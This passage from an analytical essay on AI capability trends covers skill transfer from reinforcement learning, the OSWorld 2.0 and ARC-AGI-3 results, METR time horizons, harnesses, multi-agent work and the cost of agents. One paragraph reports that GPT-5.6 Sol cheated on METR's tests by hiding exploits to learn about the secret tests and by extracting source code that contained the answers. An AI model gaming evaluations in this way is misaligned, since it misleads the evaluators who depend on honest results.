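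Developers can get around this by building copies of websites. That takes a lot of labour, but Patel expects rapid progress once coding agents can build faithful copies themselves. He sees no similar workaround for training models to win court cases or elections. The result may take months or years, and nobody can replay the case or campaign with one decision changed to see whether it affected the result. A model would have to learn such work from very little experience.

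Slow progress in computer use doesn't prove this by itself. Patel accepts that pretraining also includes much less high-quality visual material, and that video quickly fills a model's context.

### What agents get wrong on long computer jobs

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 computer jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through email and bank records, reacting to an email that arrives partway through, and asking the user about an inconsistency.

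The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the jobs in the new test within 500 steps. The same model scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, whose tasks are far shorter. With credit for partly finished work, its average on the new test was 54.8%. Since each finished job counts as 100%, the unfinished ones averaged (54.8 − 20.6)/79.4, or about 43%, so one forgotten step at the end doesn't explain most of the missing credit.

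OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for the company's September 2026 model. That figure includes partial credit, so we can't tell from it how far the 20.6% has risen.

The way XLANG Lab built the test supports Patel. The team made its own versions of 31 websites because real sites change their layouts and block bots, and a small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. When the team asked a language model for task ideas, the results had unrealistic files, unrelated steps strung together, and scoring rules that an agent could exploit.

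The failures fit his argument less well. Agents handled individual clicks and code well, but they dropped instructions, missed new messages, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped checks. They spent less than 7% of their budget finding and fixing their own mistakes. Broad practice is supposed to teach the general working habits that prevent these failures. But a typical coding environment doesn't reward an agent for asking a question or noticing a late email, so agents may have had little practice at either.

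Programming skill can still carry over if the harness lets the agent do part of an office job by programming. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) can run scripts and shell commands on the test machine, while the main official baselines typically only click and type.

### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, there may be little new skill to carry over. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether training adds new abilities by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They used problems in mathematics, code and questions about images, and counted a problem as solvable if at least one of many attempts was correct. The trained models did better on a single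 attempt, but the original models usually overtook them when both had a few hundred attempts.

To see how this can happen, suppose the original model solves one of two problems 60% of the time and the other 2% of the time, while the trained model solves them 95% and 0% of the time. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 47.5% and the original 31%. After 256 attempts at each problem, the original has almost certainly solved both, but the trained model has solved only the first.

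Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR, as developers then used it, mostly taught models to find solutions they could already produce. Distillation from a stronger model did add new ones.

Lucky guesses make this result harder to interpret. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. But Yue and colleagues found sound reasoning when they read solutions to some of the hardest problems, and guessing can't explain the results on code. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) used another model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. By this measure, a trained model stayed ahead on AIME even after many attempts, though the checking model can also make mistakes.

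Other researchers reply that the training was too short or too narrow. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions. The trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the original model failed on every attempt. The gains were smallest where the original was already strong, which may be why tests on familiar mathematics show so little improvement.

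Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether skill carries over by teaching a model made-up functions for changing strings of letters, then using reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions. The model became better at combinations of three or more. Practice on single functions didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on correct solutions to the two-function problems. The skill of combining also carried over to a number puzzle, but only when the model already knew that puzzle's basic operations.

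So reinforcement learning can build new skills, at least in small experiments, but it builds them out of parts that the model already has.

### Between subjects, and from short tasks to long ones

Pretraining supplies most of those parts, and this seems to determine how far practice carries over. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models on six kinds of problem. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they practised on other subjects, but improved at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mainly by practising those same tasks. The team attributes the difference to pretraining data, which contains much more mathematics, code and science.

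Charlie Zhang and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on artificial problems, so they could directly control how much of each setting the pretraining text included. After reinforcement learning, the models could apply a skill in a new setting if examples of that setting had made up about 1% of the pretraining text, but not if there had been almost none.

How well skills carry over also depends on the training method. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics in two ways. The version trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved its abilities in other subjects, while the version fine-tuned on worked solutions lost some of them. The BoxNet result in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* is consistent with this, since practice on mathematics alone helped with a planning puzzle, though the model still failed nine times out of ten.

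Patel doubts that skill carries over from short tasks to long ones. His evidence is a remark by Amodei that models may get worse when given longer contexts than they were trained on. Patel admits he may be reading too much into it, and he probably is, since a model can fail to use a long text properly for reasons unrelated to planning.

Sumeet Motwani and colleagues (2025) tested the question more directly by training a model on chains of primary-school mathematics problems, in which each answer feeds into the next, and lengthening the chains as training went on. The model's accuracy on harder contest problems rose, about doubling in the best case. Developers can apparently build some long training tasks from short problems, but these chains have a fixed order and one checkable answer. In OSWorld 2.0, agents have to keep track of several sources and changing instructions, and the share of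 tasks they fully completed fell towards zero for the longest tasks.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small games that test whether a model can work out new rules for itself. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games have no instructions and no stated goal, so the player has to find out what it controls, what the objects do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols.

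A completed level earns

(human actions / agent's actions)²

with a cap slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so an agent that finishes only the first level, with twice the human number of actions, scores 1.7% for the game.

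When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it made almost no progress beyond a few introductory levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's minimal harness. Both scores come from private games, which are harder than the 25 public ones and mostly use different rules.

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of ten testers finished each game. But OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

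### The model, the harness and training for the test

Astra scored 99.9% on the same private games with a different harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. The standard harness keeps the notes the model writes but discards its hidden reasoning after each move. The adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and replaces the history with a summary when it gets too long (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
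|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no hidden reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model with no hidden reasoning reasons in the visible reply, where the harness can preserve it.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* correctly points out that widespread comparisons of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed results from two different harnesses. But its headline overstates the harness's role. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra scored far higher on harder games with much the same help, so its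 99.9% required a better model as well as better memory.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that one specially built harness took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0.0% on another. The harness's designer had supplied the strategy. High scores on the public games prove little for the same reason, and the foundation itself released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with an official 30.16%. Outsiders can play only the public games, so the Strands Agents figure presumably comes from those.

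It's harder to rule out that developers trained for the test. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, deliberately or not. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's standard colour for each number, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the colours or the benchmark. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the successful solutions. If Astra practised on many lookalike games, its score shows that skill carries over to new rules within a familiar format. If it didn't, the result is much stronger evidence for the scaling view.

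Either way, Astra learned these games from very little experience. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI. But the games are the kind of domain Patel considers easy to practise, because they have fixed rules and clear endings, and a developer can run and reset them as often as it likes. ARC Prize doesn't claim Astra is AGI.

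Open models remain far behind on the competition's separate hidden games, which they must play offline on one graphics card within nine hours. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, reports a score of 16.53 in November, compared with 1.21 for the winner of the first milestone. His program converts the grid into a list of objects and spatial relations for the model. He concludes that perception, more than planning, holds models back, but his direct comparison of input formats was a single trial with one model. Astra didn't need his program, which contains a good deal of Banwait's own understanding of such games.

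A score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 leaves almost no room for the benchmark to measure improvement in newer frontier models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's November model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments. The result is OpenAI's own, and the scores include partial credit.

### Long context, notes and parameter updates

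Skill that doesn't carry over from training can still come from learning on the job. The simplest way is to keep everything in the context. A Transformer stores some numbers for each token it reads and consults them whenever it predicts another. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the storage per token is

2 × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 megabytes

A new employee who reads and hears 2,000 words an hour would take in about 2 million words, or 2.7 million tokens, over six months of working days. Holding those tokens in memory for a single session would take nearly 900 gigabytes, the memory of 11 H100 chips. Newer designs store much less per token, so Amodei may be right that this is an engineering problem.

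Models can also have difficulty using so much text well. In early 2025, Ali Modarressi and colleagues asked models questions that shared almost no words with the sentence containing the answer. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens. Later models handle long texts better, but OpenAI still finds that filling more of the context window can slightly impair performance.

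Notes are much smaller. The model writes down what it has learned, and the harness puts the notes into the next prompt. Astra invented a compact shorthand for its game notes, recording positions, rules and plans. Agno, a company that sells agent software, reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that a small Gemini model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42 with notes from GPT-5.6, while the model used a third as many tokens. Since Agno used only the public games, the notes probably worked much like a walkthrough written by an earlier player. Such notes are useful in an office where the same jobs recur, but the result isn't evidence that the small model became better at learning new games.

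A model that relies on notes loses whatever it didn't write down. Astra's 36-point gap between harnesses at maximum effort gives some idea of how much this can hurt performance. A mistaken note also misleads every later session. When Banwait's program guessed from a single frame what objects in unfamiliar games did, only 6% to 50% of its guesses were right, so he had it label them as guesses and suggest a quick test for each. Some skills can't be conveyed in notes at all, just as a beginner can't learn to play like a grandmaster by reading the grandmaster's notebook.

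Updating the model's parameters could store such skills. Patel argues that developers waste their most valuable data, because 30% to 50% of a laboratory's compute goes to serving users and the model learns nothing from that use. In 2025, the company behind the programming tool Cursor showed that learning from users can work for a narrow task. Several times a day, it retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, rewarding suggestions that users accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. But Cursor gets feedback within seconds on hundreds of millions of suggestions a day, whereas a lawyer may wait a year for a verdict.

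A well-known problem is forgetting: an update that stores new information can overwrite what the model already knew. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions. Ordinary fine-tuning cut its score by 89%. Updating only a small set of memory parameters that the new facts activated unusually strongly cut it by 11%.

In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues proposed on-policy distillation with a model as its own teacher. The teacher copy sees a demonstration in its context that the student copy doesn't. The model learned several skills in succession and forgot much less than with ordinary fine-tuning. The method turns in-context learning into a lasting change in the model, but the teacher can pass on only what it picks up from the demonstration.

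These experiments cover a few skills or a batch of facts, far less than someone would learn in six months in a job. Updates shared between customers could also leak one customer's secrets to another. Separate updates avoid that, but the developer then has to spread the cost of each update over a single customer's sessions, which weakens the amortisation argument. The developer also has to keep testing the model as it changes.

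### A test on work nobody has practised

To decide between the views, a developer could train three versions of one pretrained model with equal compute and give them the same test. The first would practise only mathematics and code, the second would practise in thousands of varied environments that exclude the tested work, and the third would practise on a close copy of that work. The test might be 100 long jobs in business software released after pretraining ended, with people playing the customers and suppliers. Only fully completed jobs would count.

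Suppose the version trained on mathematics and code finished 20% of the jobs, the broadly trained one 40%, and the one with direct practice 60%. Broad practice would then have produced half the gain of direct practice. With 100 jobs, the 20-point gain would be about three times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. A score close to 60% for the broadly trained version would strongly favour the scaling view. If that version stayed near 20%, the data view would be right about this kind of work, and developers would have to build an environment for each new occupation.

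Comparing early jobs with later ones could also show whether the broadly trained version learns as it works. If it did clearly better on the last 20 jobs than on the first 20, using only its context and notes, it could make up for missing practice by learning on the job. If it was still making the same mistakes at the end, training in more environments of other kinds would probably not help much, and the case for parameter updates or a new way of learning would be far stronger.

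## How long a task agents can complete, and why

Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed only a fifth of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which take a skilled person about an hour and a half. Yet METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, estimates that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a person 12 hours. These results can both be right because the 12-hour figure, known as a time horizon, applies only to the collection of tasks used to measure it. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the best-known claims about how long a task agents can complete are based on them.

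### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and report that people typically made about four attempts per task and that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without valid human times.

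The agent then makes six separate runs at each task, and a program scores them. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β × log2(t)

P is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At P = 50% the left side is zero, so log2(t) = α/β. For example, if α were 5.6 and β were 0.8, log2(t) would be 7 and the 50% horizon would be 128 minutes. At P = 80% the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, so the 80% horizon would be about 39 minutes.

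A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would need less time. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that all of its tasks are self-contained and none involves interaction with a person, whereas most months-long work requires collaboration.

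### From four minutes to at least sixteen hours

Most of the values below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the rest from METR and its staff.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
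| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon's doubling time depends heavily on the period measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. On that set, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

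Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and found that it hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models covered most of this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so the growth in those years looks more impressive than it was. But this can't explain the rapid growth since then. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months.

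The latest values are very uncertain because METR has few tasks that the best models can't do. Of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, METR had measured human times for only five. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote on Twitter that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered the estimate to 12 in March 2026 after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting. Mythos Preview did so well that METR attached a warning to every value above 16 hours.

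Even so, the horizon grew faster than well-informed people expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had covered so much of that distance that by early March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

Cheating has since made the measurement even harder. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard harness. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The resulting horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such runs as failures, counted them as successes or left them out.

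METR has therefore added other kinds of test. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five difficult tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a test of conceptual reasoning (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) followed in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the new plot includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models did poorly on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

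### Small gains in reliability, much longer tasks

Simple arithmetic explains how horizons can grow so quickly while models seem to improve only a little. Suppose a job consists of n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the job. The agent finishes with probability p^n, so half of its runs have failed by step

n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps until half of runs have failed |
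|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

For high values of p, n is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can complete, however low the rate already is. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look like progress levelling off on a test of single steps, but it makes n about ten times larger.

Real agents can also repair mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, it gets as far as one that makes errors on 0.1%. But repairs add steps, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If each operation succeeds 99% of the time, that lowers the chance of finishing from 82% to 45%. Steps also differ greatly in importance. In one run from that study, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes,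 and only two changed anything in the outside world. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues directly tested how well models execute long tasks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then told them at every turn which words to look up and add to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Small and large models both did the first step almost perfectly, but the large ones kept the total correct for many more turns, a benefit of size that a short test would have missed.

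The experiment also showed that errors aren't independent. When Sinha and colleagues filled the history with wrong totals, the models, including larger ones, made more mistakes on later turns. A model predicts what comes next, and another error becomes more likely after a record full of errors. Models trained to reason before answering were mostly unaffected. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed fairly stable with reasoning switched on. It also warns that asking a model to reconsider can lead it to change correct answers to wrong ones, so an evaluation should count these changes as well as the corrections.

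In the same task, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single reply. Reinforcement learning on reasoning seems to have made this possible when greater model size alone could not, which fits the scaling view's emphasis on practice. However, adding numbers is much simpler than noticing that a customer's late email has changed the job.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a fixed chance of decaying each second. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

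P = 2^(−t/h)

Setting P to 80% gives t = 0.32 × h, so the 80% horizon should always be 32% of the 50% horizon. This can be tested on METR's original set of tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists the values for o3 and GPT-5, and AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon Ord's model predicts | 80% horizon METR measured |
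|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 290 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The model fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet well, but the fit gets steadily worse for later models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the measured value is less than a third of the predicted one. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because the values for the three later models predate the March 2026 correction, and the kind of mistake it corrected can make fitted curves too flat. But the artefact would have to be very large to account for a factor of three.

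The mismatch rules out a single constant failure rate for all tasks, but doesn't show what should replace it. Ord himself concluded in 2026 that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. The agent's failure rate is constant within each task. Averaged over both kinds, success falls to 80% at about 20 minutes and to 50% at 97 minutes. The first time is 21% of the second, whereas it would be 32% if every task had the same half-life. The long tasks that the agent completes are nearly all easy ones, so the agent appears to become less likely to fail once it gets past the start of a task.

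If the failure rate is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed four times in a row at a task as to succeed once at a task four times as long. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length. The horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of the horizon for a single success. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the four-success horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, so different runs of the same task agree more often than they would if failure rates were constant.

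Zhao's analysis of pairs of runs also supports this. For five frontier models on METR's original tasks, the results are inconsistent with a constant or falling failure rate. On the newer tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. The finding on the original tasks means either that agents become more likely to fail as they go on, which would fit what Sinha and colleagues saw, or that human time is only a loose guide to how hard a task is for a model. The second explanation seems likelier, because many of the long tasks have guessed times and difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30.

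Retrying helps less when an agent fails repeatedly at the same tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance at every such task, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. But if it can never do a third of the tasks, it can complete at most 67% of them, however many times it tries.

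### A better model, a better harness or more compute

METR usually evaluates each new model with one agent in a fairly simple harness, so its series mostly reflects changes in the models. Newer models also generate far more reasoning than earlier ones, so each attempt uses more compute. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, separates these two causes by testing models released over 18 months on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Increasing this to 100 million tokens improved a model's result by at most 59%.

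Eighteen months of model improvements therefore mattered much more than a tenfold increase in tokens. But a newer model may be better mainly because it can use a large number of tokens effectively. GPT-4o had little training in long reasoning, so it would probably have wasted most of the extra tokens. RLVR trained later models to use them well, so "a better model" and "more compute per attempt" are partly the same improvement.

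*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses questions from 43 benchmarks to measure how well models answer without writing out any reasoning. It estimates that, under this condition, GPT-5.5 correctly answers half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. This horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019, while METR's agent horizon doubled every three to four months over the last part of that period. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the contrast suggests that much of the recent growth in the agent horizon came from models learning to work through problems in many steps, and less from getting better at answering immediately.

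Changing the harness has had mixed effects. In early 2026 METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the commercial harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI built for those models. Neither clearly beat METR's own harness on the time-horizon tasks. Memory seems to be the important exception, judging by GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3. Coding agents probably lose less in a simple harness because the codebase serves as their memory.

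None of these experiments shows whether the models themselves improved through better data, more practice or better training methods.

### Many agents at once

Developers can also run many agents on one job. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technologist and writer Ramez Naam argues that adding agents mostly adds speed (Naam, 2026). In his view, more agents let a company solve many problems sooner, but their benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. He says forecasts of runaway AI progress assume far larger gains from parallel agents than experiments have found, though he admits there are fewer such experiments than he'd like.

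Probability explains part of the pattern. If each agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem and a checker can recognise the solution, 100 independent agents have a 63% chance of solving it, and 500 are almost certain to. But if the model lacks an idea that the solution needs, a million copies will probably lack it too. Copies are also far from independent. Zhao reports, from Nguyen and Fithian's work, that in METR's data a model's repeated runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

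*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the best controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, with the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent, because the agents used tokens to talk to each other and had fewer left for the plan.

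Naam also points out that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of experiments depends on how many chips are available to run them, and agents may have used the tokens to choose better experiments or do other work.

The best evidence on the other side comes from large projects. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the C programming language. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing about $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. The agents worked well in parallel while there were many separate tests to pass. But compiling Linux was one enormous test, so all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most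 of the files with an existing compiler, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different part of Linux.

In his introduction to Naam's essay, the economist Noah Smith mentions OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many people credit the solution to a large group of agents. If the proof holds, it shows that a large group can take part in a conceptual breakthrough. But nobody has reported what one agent could have done with the same model and the same total compute, so we don't know how much using a group helped.

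Naam is probably right about problems that can't be divided or checked, but he underestimates how often people can divide a problem once they can check the parts. Parallel agents can't explain the growth in METR's series, because METR leaves out tasks that split easily and normally runs one agent at a time.

### What agents finish in real work

In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete its researchers' own tasks without help.

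| Human time the task would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October figures imply a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks half a year earlier. Real requests are often vague, depend on earlier conversations with colleagues, and involve software that nobody prepared for an agent. Success also depends on the kind of work, not only its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

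In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses a stricter standard. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's results and Epoch AI's capability index give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

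The low level is hard to dispute, but the slow growth depends on the choice of 80% as the success threshold. In October, agents did better on tasks of 4 to 8 hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the success rate fell by about the same amount again for tasks of 8 to 16 hours, it would be roughly 25%, close to the March rate for tasks of 2 to 4 hours. Task length at that success rate would then have doubled twice in seven months, about the pace METR has measured. The March and October figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

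An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If an agent fails at a constant rate, its 80% horizon is 32% of its 50% horizon. If 15% of requests also fail because the requests themselves are faulty, that figure drops to 11%. Naam tries to correct for such failures, but a small error in the correction changes his answer a great deal. For someone who has to rely on the agent, these failures matter as much as any others.

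Agents' work can also pass the tests without being usable. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. In another METR study, from 2026, open-source maintainers said they would reject about half of the agent-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

The difference shows up across the software industry too. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yuan Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users, and agents that write code faster remove little of that work.

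### The cost of a finished task

An agent with a 50% chance of success can still be worth using if attempts are cheap and mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose a person tries the agent once, checks the result and does the job by hand if it failed. The expected cost is

c + v + (1 − P) × H

where c is the cost of the attempt, v the cost of checking it and H the cost of having a person do the job. Using the agent saves money when P × H is greater than c + v.

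For a four-hour job done by someone who costs $150 an hour, H is $600. If an agent costs $20 and succeeds 35% of the time, and checking its work takes half an hour, the expected cost is $20 + $75 + $390 = $485, about a fifth less than H. If checking takes two hours, the expected cost rises to $710, which is more than H. With a success rate of 80%, the expected cost would be $440 even with two hours of checking. Long horizons are therefore most valuable where a program can do the checking, which is also where RLVR works best.

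The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR measured costs directly on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work to make training 1% faster, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, though it calls this figure very uncertain. It then had six models try to improve an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running the agent. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

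The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that around 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. Agents gave good value for the first few thousand dollars and then ran out of ideas, while people kept finding improvements.

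OpenAI's researchers evidently think the expense is worthwhile. In October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median amount would pay for 16 hours of work at METR's rate. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. This is a survey answer from people who make the product, but AI researchers compete for computing power more than anything else.

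## What could slow or speed both trends

Developers have improved what models learn and how long they can work by adding more text, practice tasks and chips every year, and any of these could run short. AI agents that do research could ease a shortage by finding methods that need less of all three, but these agents also have limits.

### When the text runs out

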